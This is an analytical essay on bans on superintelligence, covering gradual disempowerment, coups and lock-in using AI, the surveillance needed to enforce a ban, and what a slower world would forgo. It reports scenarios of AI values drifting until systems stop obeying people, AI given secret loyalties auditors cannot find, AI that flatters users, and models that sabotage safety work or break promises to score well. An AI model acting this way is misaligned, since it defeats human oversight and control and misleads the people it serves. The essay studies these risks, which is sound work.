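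Formal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king cannot decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. One critic objects that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual decline. That objection fits Charles I, who was beheaded. But his successors lost their remaining power too, much of it peacefully, and they kept the title, the palaces and the ceremonies, so people who looked only at these might not have noticed that control had moved.

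The right to vote is a better reason for optimism. Pensioners in democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. If elections remained fair, people without jobs could use them to demand a share of AI profits. But elections depend on officials who count the votes honestly and soldiers who accept the result. If AI replaced those people, votes would matter only as far as whoever controlled the AI was willing to respect them.

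Everyone else would be in much the same position whether or not a few owners kept control. If 10,000 people owned the AI economy, 99.9999% of the world's population would have lost their economic power. The future might still go well if those owners were generous, or if other people could eventually take back some of that power.

### Would AI warn people in time?

If AI is truthful and aligned, people could ask it where society is heading. The notes argue that superintelligent assistants would warn the leaders of a few countries and AI companies that they were about to lose control, and that these leaders are few enough that they could agree to stop. According to the notes, millions of superintelligent systems would also fix any remaining flaws in alignment while the process was under way.

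Anyone who supports a ban on superintelligence can't also count on superintelligent advisers to warn people about gradual disempowerment or find a way out of it. The AI that a ban permitted could still give a warning, since human researchers already have, but it might be much less useful for finding a way out. Losing that help may well be worth it, because the ban would also remove the most dangerous systems.

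A warning may not be enough. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both keep human managers, but only 8 if both automate, because some of their customers lose their jobs. If only one automates, it earns 14 and its rival earns 4. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by automating (14 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 4), so both automate and end up worse off than if neither had. Honest advisers could explain this to both companies without changing the result. A government could change it by taxing automation, and two companies that expected to compete for decades might learn to cooperate. Both remedies are harder when the competitors are countries in an arms race, because no government has authority over them.

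People might also choose not to listen. In the notes' strongest scenario for gradual disempowerment, about 20 companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, while those who want the truth invest less in AI and lose influence. The thumbs-up ratings in Sharma's data make this a little more plausible.

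### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline, such as those by Kulveit and others, describe each loss leading to further losses but leave out resistance. He thinks this is unrealistic because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. He expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the technology is advanced enough to cause the predicted harm, and different countries could take very different paths.

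If the world adopted a global ban, that would be strong evidence for Jedlička's view, because people would already have forced governments and rich companies to give up something valuable. They might do the same when AI threatened their jobs. But people organise most easily against a clear danger, and a campaign that had just won a ban on superintelligence might struggle to keep its supporters interested in less obvious problems, such as how tax offices are staffed.

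Because the process is slow, people also have time to react. The notes suggest leaving much of the work until the problem is easier to see, whereas people might discover a takeover only when it was too late to stop. Waiting is sensible for harms that people can reverse, but risky if they are losing their ability to respond. By the time most voters have lost their jobs, they may also have lost the unions, newspapers and parties through which they would have complained.

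### Would losing influence be bad?

Some people would welcome handing decisions over to AI. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake, and people with excellent healthcare and plenty of free time might not miss governing.

How much people would lose by handing control to AI depends largely on whether they could take it back. A patient who follows her doctor's advice gives up some control, but she can find another doctor. People who had permanently handed over their economy, government and army would have to hope that AI or its owners went on treating them well. If the AI had misunderstood what people wanted, nobody could correct it. Someone who cares only about welfare might accept that risk if the AI seemed reliable enough, but someone who thinks self-government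 is part of a good life would count the handover as a loss even if everything else went well.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. His estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment, and the evidence on work and delegation is far too limited to support such a precise figure. His view differs from the one in the notes mostly because of disagreement about how well people can coordinate under competitive pressure, and nobody has good data on that for a world with advanced AI.

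### Drift after a handover

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has described a version in which AI behaves well at first and changes later.

1. AI and robots go from producing 10% of economic output to nearly all of it, within one to ten years.
2. People retire because their work is no longer worth much. They keep their titles, but AI makes the decisions.
3. Almost all AI systems are content to work for people, though their values differ slightly from human ones.
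4. Those values drift under the pressure of competition and through a kind of cultural evolution among AI systems.
5. Eventually the AI systems decide to stop obeying people, who lose control for good or die out.

Nobody has to be deceived in this scenario, so tests for hidden bad intentions at the handover would find nothing. Barnett still gives the scenario less than a 50% chance, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the problem.

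The most serious objection is that aligned AI would try to stay aligned. Whether it would succeed depends on what it is aligned to. If each generation of AI kept 99% of its predecessor's commitment to human interests, about half would be left after 70 generations (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). But if people checked each generation against what they wanted, the loss would stay near 1% instead of building up. An AI that tries to do what people would want after careful thought would have a reason to ask for these checks, because people would presumably want them.

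Barnett replies that creating a new AI may be so cheap that people do it constantly, without considering the effect on the whole population of AI systems. Each change would look harmless when it happened. His critics answer that if an AI's values changed, its owner would be the first to suffer and would want to replace it. Replacement would work against obvious changes, but an owner would probably keep using an AI whose values had drifted a little if it still made money.

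In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a trait that training did not reward faded over ten generations of models. A model's concern for people might fade in the same way if companies rewarded only profit, although the companies could renew it with more training.

Another critic objects that superintelligence would arrive within a few years of AGI, before slow drift had time to matter. A ban on superintelligence that held would remove this objection. If the ban still allowed AGI, AI of roughly human ability might run the economy for decades or longer, giving its values much more time to drift. The extra time would also help people study and correct the drift, as long as they still had the power to do so.

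### How capable AI has to be, and which bans would stop the process

None of the steps requires AI that is better than the best humans. It only has to be good enough to replace an ordinary worker and cheap enough that someone wants to make the switch.

| Step | What AI must be able to do | Position in late 2026 | Limits that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace most office workers | Finish ordinary projects reliably for less than a wage | Partly there: the best agent handles about two in five freelance projects | A ban on AGI, or on models better than today's |
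| Replace most manual workers | Control cheap, safe robots | Mostly not there | Limits on specialised AI as well as general AI |
| Produce most culture | Write, draw and converse in ways people enjoy | Largely there | Removing existing models, or rules on how people use them |
| Run much of the state | Draft laws, judge claims and replace police and soldiers | There for drafting, much less for force | Rules on government use |
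| Barnett's handover | Run nearly the whole economy with little supervision | Not there | A ban on AGI |

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would prevent none of these steps, because it would leave AGI legal. It might speed some of them up if companies barred from building superintelligence invested instead in selling AGI to employers.

The American bill would do more, though largely by accident. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the American government. That definition would not cover gradual disempowerment, which happens without anyone planning it or carrying it out. The summary also covers AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, which would include most systems able to replace office workers. The later wording requires AI to exceed people, so it would stop fewer of these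 systems, though the separate ban on AI that can automate AI research would still stop many. The new department could also approve advanced models that fell outside these bans. If it judged each model only on its own safety, it could approve hundreds of individually safe systems that together took over most jobs.

The MIRI draft would hold AI near its present level if the research ban worked. Companies could then replace people only in work that existing models and specialised AI can do. That could still be a lot of work, because firms have barely begun to reorganise around the agents they already have. Lorry drivers could lose their jobs even if the ban worked as intended, because the draft exempts self-driving cars. But people would probably keep most roles that require long projects or broad judgement, which would give them some bargaining power.

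Aguirre's proposal to ban AGI but allow tools comes closer to addressing the cause, because a tool needs someone to direct it. He writes on his website, Keep The Future Human, that he expects AI tools to remain an enormous industry even with limits on computing. But tools can still reduce the number of people an employer needs. If a design firm's tools make each designer four times as productive and its orders only double, the firm needs half as many designers. The remaining designers could still refuse a job or go on strike, which they could not do in an economy run by autonomous agents.

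Governments could also limit the amount of AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. With fewer chips to run agents, companies would have to use agents for the most valuable work and keep hiring people for the rest. This effect would weaken as better software let companies run more agents on the same chips, and companies could avoid the moratorium by building data centres abroad.

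The most direct approach is to restrict what people use AI for. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, a blog post by jesswhittles, suggests reserving particular jobs for humans in politics, infrastructure and other areas where people need to keep power. This would protect people's collective influence without trying to save every job. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on development, because millions of employers can use the most advanced models, while only a handful of companies can train them. People could also hold reserved jobs without really making the decisions. A judge who has to decide 200 cases a day will sign whatever the AI has drafted, so a law that kept human judges would have to limit their caseload too.

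## The argument that weaker AI, or the ban itself, could entrench power

People could also lose control of their future to a president, a general or a company that might use AI well below superintelligence to seize power and keep it. A ban on superintelligence would not prohibit that AI. Some critics argue that the ban itself poses a separate danger, because enforcing it would take so much surveillance and central authority that the enforcers could become tyrants.

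### Taking power with fewer people

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, recounts how staff and lawmakers barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle and asked if he was ashamed, and he backed away. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

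Tokson, a law professor, argues that automated forces would not have hesitated. The commander of a mostly automated police force also has fewer people to win over, and fewer who might leak evidence of abuses. Cameras, drones and software can watch a city for much less than officers would cost.

Police in Chicago and New York already use networks of thousands of AI cameras, and some Chinese systems raise a "Uyghur alarm" when they recognise the face of someone from that persecuted minority. Police robots are less advanced. China has patrol robots that follow wanted people until officers arrive, and New York has robot dogs that can open doors, but neither could have cleared the South Korean parliament.

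In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers how a small group could gain extreme power. It could take over an army's AI systems by training them to obey a leader instead of the law, giving them a secret loyalty, or hacking them. It could also become rich enough to ignore the government, or use AI advisers and propaganda to stop people from noticing what was happening. Coups almost never succeed in mature democracies, but elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading other forces not to intervene.

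| Step | AI it requires | Possible under a ban on superintelligence? | Possible under a ban on AGI too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track opponents and break up protests early | Face recognition and language models, both in use | Yes | Yes |
| Run ministries without staff who might refuse | Agents that reliably finish long projects; partly there | Yes | In part |
| Replace most soldiers and police | Cheap, capable robots and drones; mostly not there | Yes | In part, with specialised AI |
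| Make military AI obey one leader | Nothing extra, only a decision about training or command | Yes | Yes, for whatever the army has automated |
| Give AI a loyalty that auditors cannot find | A developer with much better AI than its auditors | Yes | Harder |
| Hack an army's AI systems | Expert hacking agents; the best models can already break into simulated company networks | Yes | Yes, if existing models stay in use |
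| Outgrow or outwit the rest of the world | AI that rapidly improves itself, probably to superintelligence | No | No |

A ban on superintelligence would prevent only the last step, but Hadshar's worst outcomes depend heavily on that step. In her fictional scenario, a company automates AI research in 2029 and sets off runaway progress. Its rivals do the same within months, but the company uses its early lead to win a strong position on a council that controls all American AI development. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and a few executives could dictate terms to foreign governments. Without that runaway progress, a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one country. Hadshar notes that no government today makes all the important decisions about the future, so the plotters would still be far from doing so.

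Plotters may also hesitate to trust an army of AI systems that could turn on them. A ban that gave researchers decades to solve alignment would remove this deterrent. Reliable AI is safer for everyone if it obeys the law, but a dictator would also want AI to be reliable.

### How well automated repression works

Surveillance may be less useful to dictators than it looks. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any system for predicting who is dangerous has to accept more false alarms to miss fewer threats. Suppose one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime, and a system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 real threats along with 9,999 innocent people. About 99% of those flagged would be innocent, and arresting them all would create new enemies.

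Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that better AI cannot solve this problem. A second, independent check that was also right 99% of the time would leave 98 real opponents and about 100 innocent people flagged. Alerts used to pile up because the second check needed an analyst, but an AI agent could now read each file cheaply. In practice the two checks would probably share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

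Better models would not stop people from adapting or officials from lying. During the pandemic, China gave people a colour code on their phones that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Such abuses added to the anger behind nationwide demonstrations that November. The government suddenly dropped most of its restrictions after the demonstrations, but it also detained some of the protesters.

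Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

Iran's rulers still needed people willing to shoot, and automated soldiers would remove that need. Limits on armed robots may therefore do more to prevent tyranny than limits on cameras, although cameras help a regime find organisers before a crowd forms. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance.

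### Making a regime last

A tyranny that falls after thirty years is terrible, but it need not deprive humanity of most of its future. The greater danger is lock-in, in which a set of values or rulers becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make lock-in possible for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say superintelligence does not seem important to their argument, which has four main steps.

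1. The regime preserves its goals. A written constitution leaves gaps that later officials can fill as they like, but a stored AI mind could judge new cases as its makers would have wanted. Digital error correction would keep the copy exact, and spare copies in many places would survive any local disaster.
2. It replaces its staff with loyal AI. Human officials want status, safety and many other things besides what their leader wants. AI systems could have the regime's goals and no others.
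3. It checks for drift. An AI that learns on the job might gradually change its values, so the regime could reset its workers often, consult an unaltered copy before important decisions, or have many copies vote.
4. It stays dominant. A regime with unrivalled economic and military power would have to watch other people only closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling in space beyond its reach.

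Voting can be very effective. If each of five copies has a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three have is only about 0.9%. This assumes that the copies drift independently, but copies with the same training might all drift in the same direction.

Together, the four steps would deal with the usual reasons regimes fall or change, including invasion, rebellion, new technology and the death of rulers. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners within months. An AI that went on judging every case as Stalin would have done could have kept them in the camps.

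Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a regime is feasible. The second step requires solving alignment, which nobody has done. They add that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI will probably rule instead. Stability could also protect good things, such as liberal democracy. Their examples of goals that an institution could preserve include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. A government could presumably enforce a ban on superintelligence in the same way, even long after superintelligence had become safe to build.

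### What would survive a ban on AGI

A ban that also covered AGI would weaken all four steps, but not equally.

The ability to preserve a goal would be the easiest to keep under a ban. A regime could already train a model to imitate a leader's opinions and, because a model is a file, copy it exactly. But today's models would probably not apply those opinions sensibly to the next century's problems, and the leader's heirs could stop consulting the model.

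Loyal enforcement would weaken more. Existing AI agents could take over much routine office work, but the regime would still need people for longer projects, most physical work and supervising the AI. Those people could refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike. The regime would also face the succession problem again, because somebody would have to take over when the ruler died. These limits are not much comfort to people living under such a regime. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and passed on power twice without AI.

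A ban on AGI would probably do the most to prevent global dominance. No country could multiply its workforce with machines and leave the others behind, so rival nuclear powers would remain as a check on one another.

Finnveden and colleagues think that AI "substantially subhuman in some areas", or the right mix of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability, so a ban on AGI would reduce the danger without removing it. Some supporters see a ban as the best available protection against extreme concentrations of power. They expect any workable ban on superintelligence to cover something close to AGI, because AGI could quickly build its successor. That is a good argument for the MIRI draft or the precursor rules in the American bill, but not for a law that stops only superintelligence.

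### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a ban would have to become more oppressive the longer it lasted.

1. Any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards, so holding every country to a ban would probably take a world government.
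2. Training keeps getting cheaper. One estimate of the computing done by the human brain suggests that about 10^24 operations could eventually be enough to train human-level AI, and in 2023 that many cost around $1 million.
3. Making chips scarce would not help for long. If an international ban made computing 11 times as expensive, and its price went on halving every two to three years, the price would return to its old level in seven to ten years.
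4. Better algorithms can come from small experiments and published ideas. Stopping them would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.
5. Keeping a ban for more than a few decades would therefore plausibly require a global police state.

Barnett quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag", an imagined collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear so that officials could spot forbidden work. He also fears that the habits of such a regime would outlast it. Decades after reunification, for example, people in eastern Germany still vote differently from those in the west.

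He says his conclusion is uncertain, and he would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence for catastrophe was too abstract to justify a police state, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality well. Researchers have since trained models that sabotage safety work and break promises in order to score well, so the evidence is less abstract now, but it still does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

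Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, opposes a pause because she thinks governments are unlikely ever to establish a global one. She also thinks that if they did, enforcing it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. Both objections could hold, because governments could fail to stop AI projects and still oppress the world, although a system too weak to do the first may also be too weak to do the second. For example, many governments have spied on their citizens for decades without stopping the drug trade.

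### Watching chips instead of people

Barnett's second step gives an estimate of 10^24 operations, which happens to be the upper limit in the MIRI draft. If the estimate is right, someone could eventually train human-level AI without exceeding the limit. The draft's research rules, which also cover more efficient chips, are meant to delay this.

As long as training still takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can leave most people alone. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the 16-chip limit is equivalent to roughly 50 to 160 such computers. That is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, and hardly any household would come near it.

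This would change if chips became much cheaper. A cluster at the limit cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, an equally powerful one would cost about $31,000 after ten years and $2,000 after twenty. It would still be legal, but millions of people could own one. If better algorithms then forced governments to lower the limit, inspectors would have to look inside homes. The longer a ban lasts and the less it slows research, the harder it would be to monitor chips without monitoring everyone.

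The research rules affect people more directly from the start. One precedent MIRI cites is the "born secret" doctrine in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anybody thinks of it. A gentler precedent is a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to do other work would be much less threatening than questioning them, though it would not stop the most determined ones.

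| Design | Whom officials watch | Main powers | Most likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety licensing | Companies that sell powerful AI | Refuse or withdraw approval | Established firms use the rules to block rivals |
| American bill | Developers, and anyone who possesses a banned model | Monitor systems, dissolve companies, imprison people | Selective prosecution under vague traits |
| MIRI draft, chip rules | Chip factories and owners of large clusters | Inspect and close sites, punish or attack violators | The United States and China control other countries' access |
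| MIRI draft, research rules | AI researchers | Question people, censor papers, bring prosecutions | Officials hide misconduct behind secrecy |
| Any ban, once training is cheap enough for homes | Potentially everyone with a computer | Search homes and read private messages | A police state |

The American bill would put fewer places under surveillance than the MIRI draft but would give prosecutors more discretion to charge individuals. Tokson warns that pervasive cameras would let police find a reason to arrest almost anyone, since nearly everybody speeds or jaywalks. The bill's broad rule on deception could expose chatbot users to prosecution in the same way.

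### A monopoly for whoever may continue

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that a ban would concentrate power even if its inspectors behaved perfectly. In the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), he says that finding out whether superintelligence is safe takes more than speculation, so somebody has to build at least large parts of it and test them in a confined setting. Under a ban, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do so, which would create a monopoly or perhaps "a global governmental cartel". Ball had made a similar point in response to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, when, according to the Marketing AI Institute, he worried that the sanctioned builders would be governments, which already have armies and police.

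Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replies that AI needs only rules like those for medicines and aircraft. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a system's benefits outweighed its harms, and any company could try. He gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose designers must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before construction starts. The law would not have to define superintelligence or choose who builds it.

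This would avoid a monopoly, but as Ball points out, it is a licensing system rather than a ban. Ball also doubts that anyone could write a safety standard for something as general as AI without giving the regulator enormous authority. He expects threatened industries to use that authority as a "cudgel", for instance by demanding proof that a model will not eliminate jobs. Tegmark also doesn't explain in his answer how a company would gather evidence about a superintelligence before building one. Reactor designers, by comparison, can calculate the risk of a meltdown because they understand the physics.

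Ball's objection applies mainly to bans that are meant to end. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, so somebody has to do the research that could convince them. The MIRI draft lists a cautious AI project under global monitoring among its possible conditions for lifting the halt, which is close to what Ball predicts. The American bill's permanent prohibition would not allow anyone to build superintelligence, so it would create no monopoly on building it. It would also give up whatever good a safe superintelligence might do.

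A body can have great power over AI without building anything. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* warns that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to the governments and industries that depend on it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first have that kind of control over large chip clusters through the Executive Council. Tests of new models would be secret by default, and the technical body's director-general would release details only if that seemed necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

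The draft does include some checks, but they protect the United States and China from each other better than they protect everyone else from the two of them. The council has to act unanimously, so neither superpower could turn the system against the other, and inspectors from both countries have to approve each large training run. Whistleblowers would have confidential channels, and the members would review the agreement every three years. A country could leave with a year's notice, though the coalition could first make sure that the country did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence.

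### Whether a ban is worse than a race

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk" but think the present course is riskier. The comparison is fair, because power would shift without a ban too. A government that won a race to superintelligence, and managed to control it, would have far more power over its own citizens than any chip inspector would. It would probably have built the system quickly and in secret, giving voters and courts little chance to object. Even without superintelligence, companies would keep selling governments better surveillance tools.

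Scher and colleagues' judgement is plausible for the first decade or two, when inspectors could concentrate on factories and data centres, but less so for a ban that lasts until powerful AI can run on home computers. The comparison also depends on how likely anyone is to control superintelligence. If control is nearly impossible, a race probably ends in extinction instead of dictatorship, which is a much stronger reason for a ban but a separate one from preventing tyranny.

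States already use force to control dangerous technology without becoming tyrannies. Democracies forbid people to keep plutonium at home, and few of their citizens feel oppressed by that. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* adds that state force is easier to avoid than other violence because it comes from a few authorities whose rules people can learn. The essay concedes that this describes a well-functioning society. The argument is least reassuring in countries where officials ignore their own laws, and a global ban would have to operate there too.

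International nuclear inspectors have worked for more than sixty years without becoming a world government, but they watch a small number of large facilities and depend on national governments to punish violators. The MIRI draft would go further by recognising a right to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on sites developing superintelligence. Attackers would have to explain themselves publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the work stopped. The council would review the attack, but it could hardly punish its own most powerful members.

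Hadshar points out that protecting people from one possible tyrant can help another. Stronger government oversight makes it harder for an AI company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A ban would also shift power from AI companies to government officials, so it would be safest in countries with independent courts and a free press, and most dangerous where one person already controls the government.

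### Containment and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity did, argued in 2025 that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents. They think containment, which keeps powerful AI in a few hands, would be hard to enforce and would weaken resilience. If only three companies may run the best models, a flaw in one company's model affects a third of users at once, and people outside those companies have fewer chances to study flaws or build defences.

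Computer security is an example of this conflict. A model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal get in. Thousands of hospitals need such a model, so restricting it to a few approved laboratories would leave many networks unrepaired. Releasing it to everyone would also give it to criminals. The American bill would forbid models that can bypass restrictions to hack into computers, which could deny hospitals the tool while criminals kept using downloaded copies. The MIRI draft would let defenders keep the models they already had.

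Other areas involve less conflict. Governments can stockpile vaccines, require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep paper records of votes without giving anyone access to stronger AI. MIRI expects its agreement to give the world time to make critical infrastructure more resilient. That expectation is reasonable as long as defenders can use the permitted models, since a halt would also stop attackers from getting better ones.

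Resisting dictators also requires some sharing of power. Hadshar suggests giving everyone access to the best AI when that is safe, and otherwise giving it to several trusted groups, such as legislators and auditors, so that no single group has a large advantage. She also wants developers to train AI to obey the law and to let auditors check it for secret loyalties. Tokson would require a human operator to direct nearly all deadly force by police robots, and would let civilian boards decide which crimes AI systems may police. A ban on superintelligence would do none of this by itself, but a legislature could include such rules in the same law, and they would also limit those who enforce the ban.

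## What a world without superintelligence would keep and forgo

If a ban held everywhere and permitted AI did no lasting harm, people would keep roughly the world they know, with its families, elections, hospitals and wars. They would forgo whatever a safe superintelligence could have given them, which might be a great deal. How bad that loss would be depends largely on how long the ban lasted and how much weight people give to those who might live in the far future.

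### Dangers that a ban would leave

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that various causes would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century. He put AI at 1 in 10. His other estimates are a rough guide to the risks that would remain under a ban on superintelligence.

| Cause | Chance within a century |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human causes | 1 in 30 |
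| Other foreseen human causes | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes, including supervolcanoes and asteroids | 1 in 10,000 |

Together these risks come to about 9% per century. If that rate held, humanity would have a 39% chance of getting through the next thousand years (0.91^10). With natural causes alone, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about a million years. So the future of a world without superintelligence would depend mostly on how people handled their other inventions, especially in biology.

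Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and other forecasters are much less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert estimated a 1% chance that engineered germs would wipe out humanity by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated 0.01%.

The blogger Scott Alexander is more pessimistic than any of them. In 2023 he wrote that without AI he saw a better than even chance that people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century, compared with a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world. His worries include man-made plagues, falling birth rates and the spread of authoritarian rule. But the two figures measure different things, because the first includes bad government, which can be reversed, unlike extinction. People can also work on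 all these problems without superintelligence. Alexander thought that short, well-designed pauses could make AI safer without adding much to the other dangers.

### Slower medicine

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that life without superintelligence is not a safe default, because about 170,000 people die every day. He expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. If a ban delayed such treatments by 20 years, about 1.2 billion people would die in the meantime. The ban would not cause all of those deaths, since even without it some people would die in accidents and others before doctors could reach them.

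Medicine would still improve under most of the proposed bans, because researchers could still use existing models and specialised medical AI. Results might come slowly, but the limits on AI would be only part of the reason. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of the human level would cut death rates soon, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people.

### Growth with fewer people

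Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century, mostly without computers. If that continued, Americans would be about seven times richer in a hundred years. The rest of the economy kept growing when American nuclear power nearly stopped expanding, and it could also keep growing under a ban on superintelligence.

A shrinking population might. In standard economic models, growth comes from new ideas, and people have the ideas. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens in these models if the population falls for good. In the simplest one, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If income per person starts at y₀ and grows at a rate g, and the population falls at a rate η, income eventually levels off at:

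y* = y₀ · e^(g/η)

Suppose income is growing by 1% a year and the population is falling by 1% a year. Income growth then slows in proportion to the population, to 0.99%, then 0.98%, and so on, and income eventually levels off at about 2.7 (e) times today's level. If new ideas also become harder to find, as they seem to have done, income levels off only 60–90% above today's level. The population halves every 69 years, so after 500 years it would have fallen from today's eight billion to about 55 million.

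Birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to keep the population steady. The coming population decline will be the first sustained one since the fourteenth-century plague, according to *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*, a digest from NBER, an American network of economists.

So far, however, falling birth rates have not held countries back. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared countries over seven decades and found that lower birth rates went with faster growth in output per working-age adult. It also found that wages grew faster in American regions with lower birth rates. Its explanation is that firms short of young workers invent and buy machines to do the work, and countries with lower birth rates did produce more patents for labour-saving technology. The economist Noah Smith doubts that this works in general. He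 argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that people are also customers, so a smaller population gives firms less reason to invent things.

These findings do not refute Jones, because a country with few births can use ideas from everywhere else. Japan can import software from California and medicines from Switzerland. If the whole world's population fell, there would be nowhere else to get ideas from, so comparisons between countries cannot show what would happen. Still, the evidence suggests that the first few decades of decline may be much less harmful than people fear. O’Sullivan, who writes for a group that campaigns for smaller populations, reports in *Two prominent economists talk up population decline* that the British economist Adair Turner also expects benefits, such as better wages for low earners and less strain on the environment.

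AI could do some of the research that people who are never born would have done. A ban limited to superintelligence would allow AGI, and millions of artificial researchers would more than make up for a shortage of human ones. Long-term stagnation is a more serious objection to a ban that also covers AGI. For stagnation to happen even under that ban, the population would have to keep falling for centuries, even though some groups still have large families. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. If that somehow continued for 300 years, there would be 13 billion Amish.

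### Values that go on changing

Robin Hanson thinks something like this will eventually happen, and that falling birth rates are a symptom of a wider problem he calls cultural drift. In his view, cultures used to improve much as species do, because there were thousands of them and those with harmful customs tended to lose wars, starve or die of disease. Trade and mass media have since merged most of them into a few very large cultures, peace and prosperity have removed most of the penalties for bad customs, and people change their customs faster than ever. Customs can therefore drift in harmful directions for a long time before anything corrects them. Hanson expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace the mainstream in the end.

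This theory is hard to test because its main example, low birth rates, also has simpler explanations, such as contraception and the cost of housing. But even if the theory is wrong, values do change. Most Europeans in 1700 accepted slavery and thought women should not vote. They would have regarded much of modern life as a loss of what they valued, and most people today are glad they could not prevent the change.

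A ban on superintelligence would not stop people's values from changing. Matthew Barnett argues that variation and selection will keep altering what people want, and that small changes between generations can add up to enormous ones. Stopping this might take a permanent and very strict global regime to prevent cultural, biological and artificial evolution, which he thinks could be worse than the changes themselves. A reader objected that whoever controlled the most powerful AI could step in when people's values moved too far. Without superintelligence, probably nobody could do that as thoroughly. People would have no guarantee that their descendants would share their values, but their descendants would be free to correct their mistakes.

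### Is permanent stagnation nearly as bad as extinction?

Some people who care mainly about the far future think never building advanced AI would be almost as great a loss as human extinction.

1. Future people matter as much as present ones, and there could be an enormous number of them.
2. Reaching such a future, for instance by settling other star systems, requires advanced AI.
3. If a ban never ends, people will stay on Earth, living about as well as they do now, until something such as a supervolcano kills them.

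In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people. That gives a population of 10^23, more than ten trillion times today's. If the value of a future is proportional to the number of people in it, extinction and permanent stagnation would both lose almost all of the value the future could have.

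But even the stagnant world would have a great many people. If Earth's population stayed at eight billion for 100,000 years, about ten trillion people would live in that time, more than a thousand times today's population. Extinction now would prevent all of those lives. Calling the two outcomes nearly equal implies that ten trillion lives hardly matter because a much larger number was possible.

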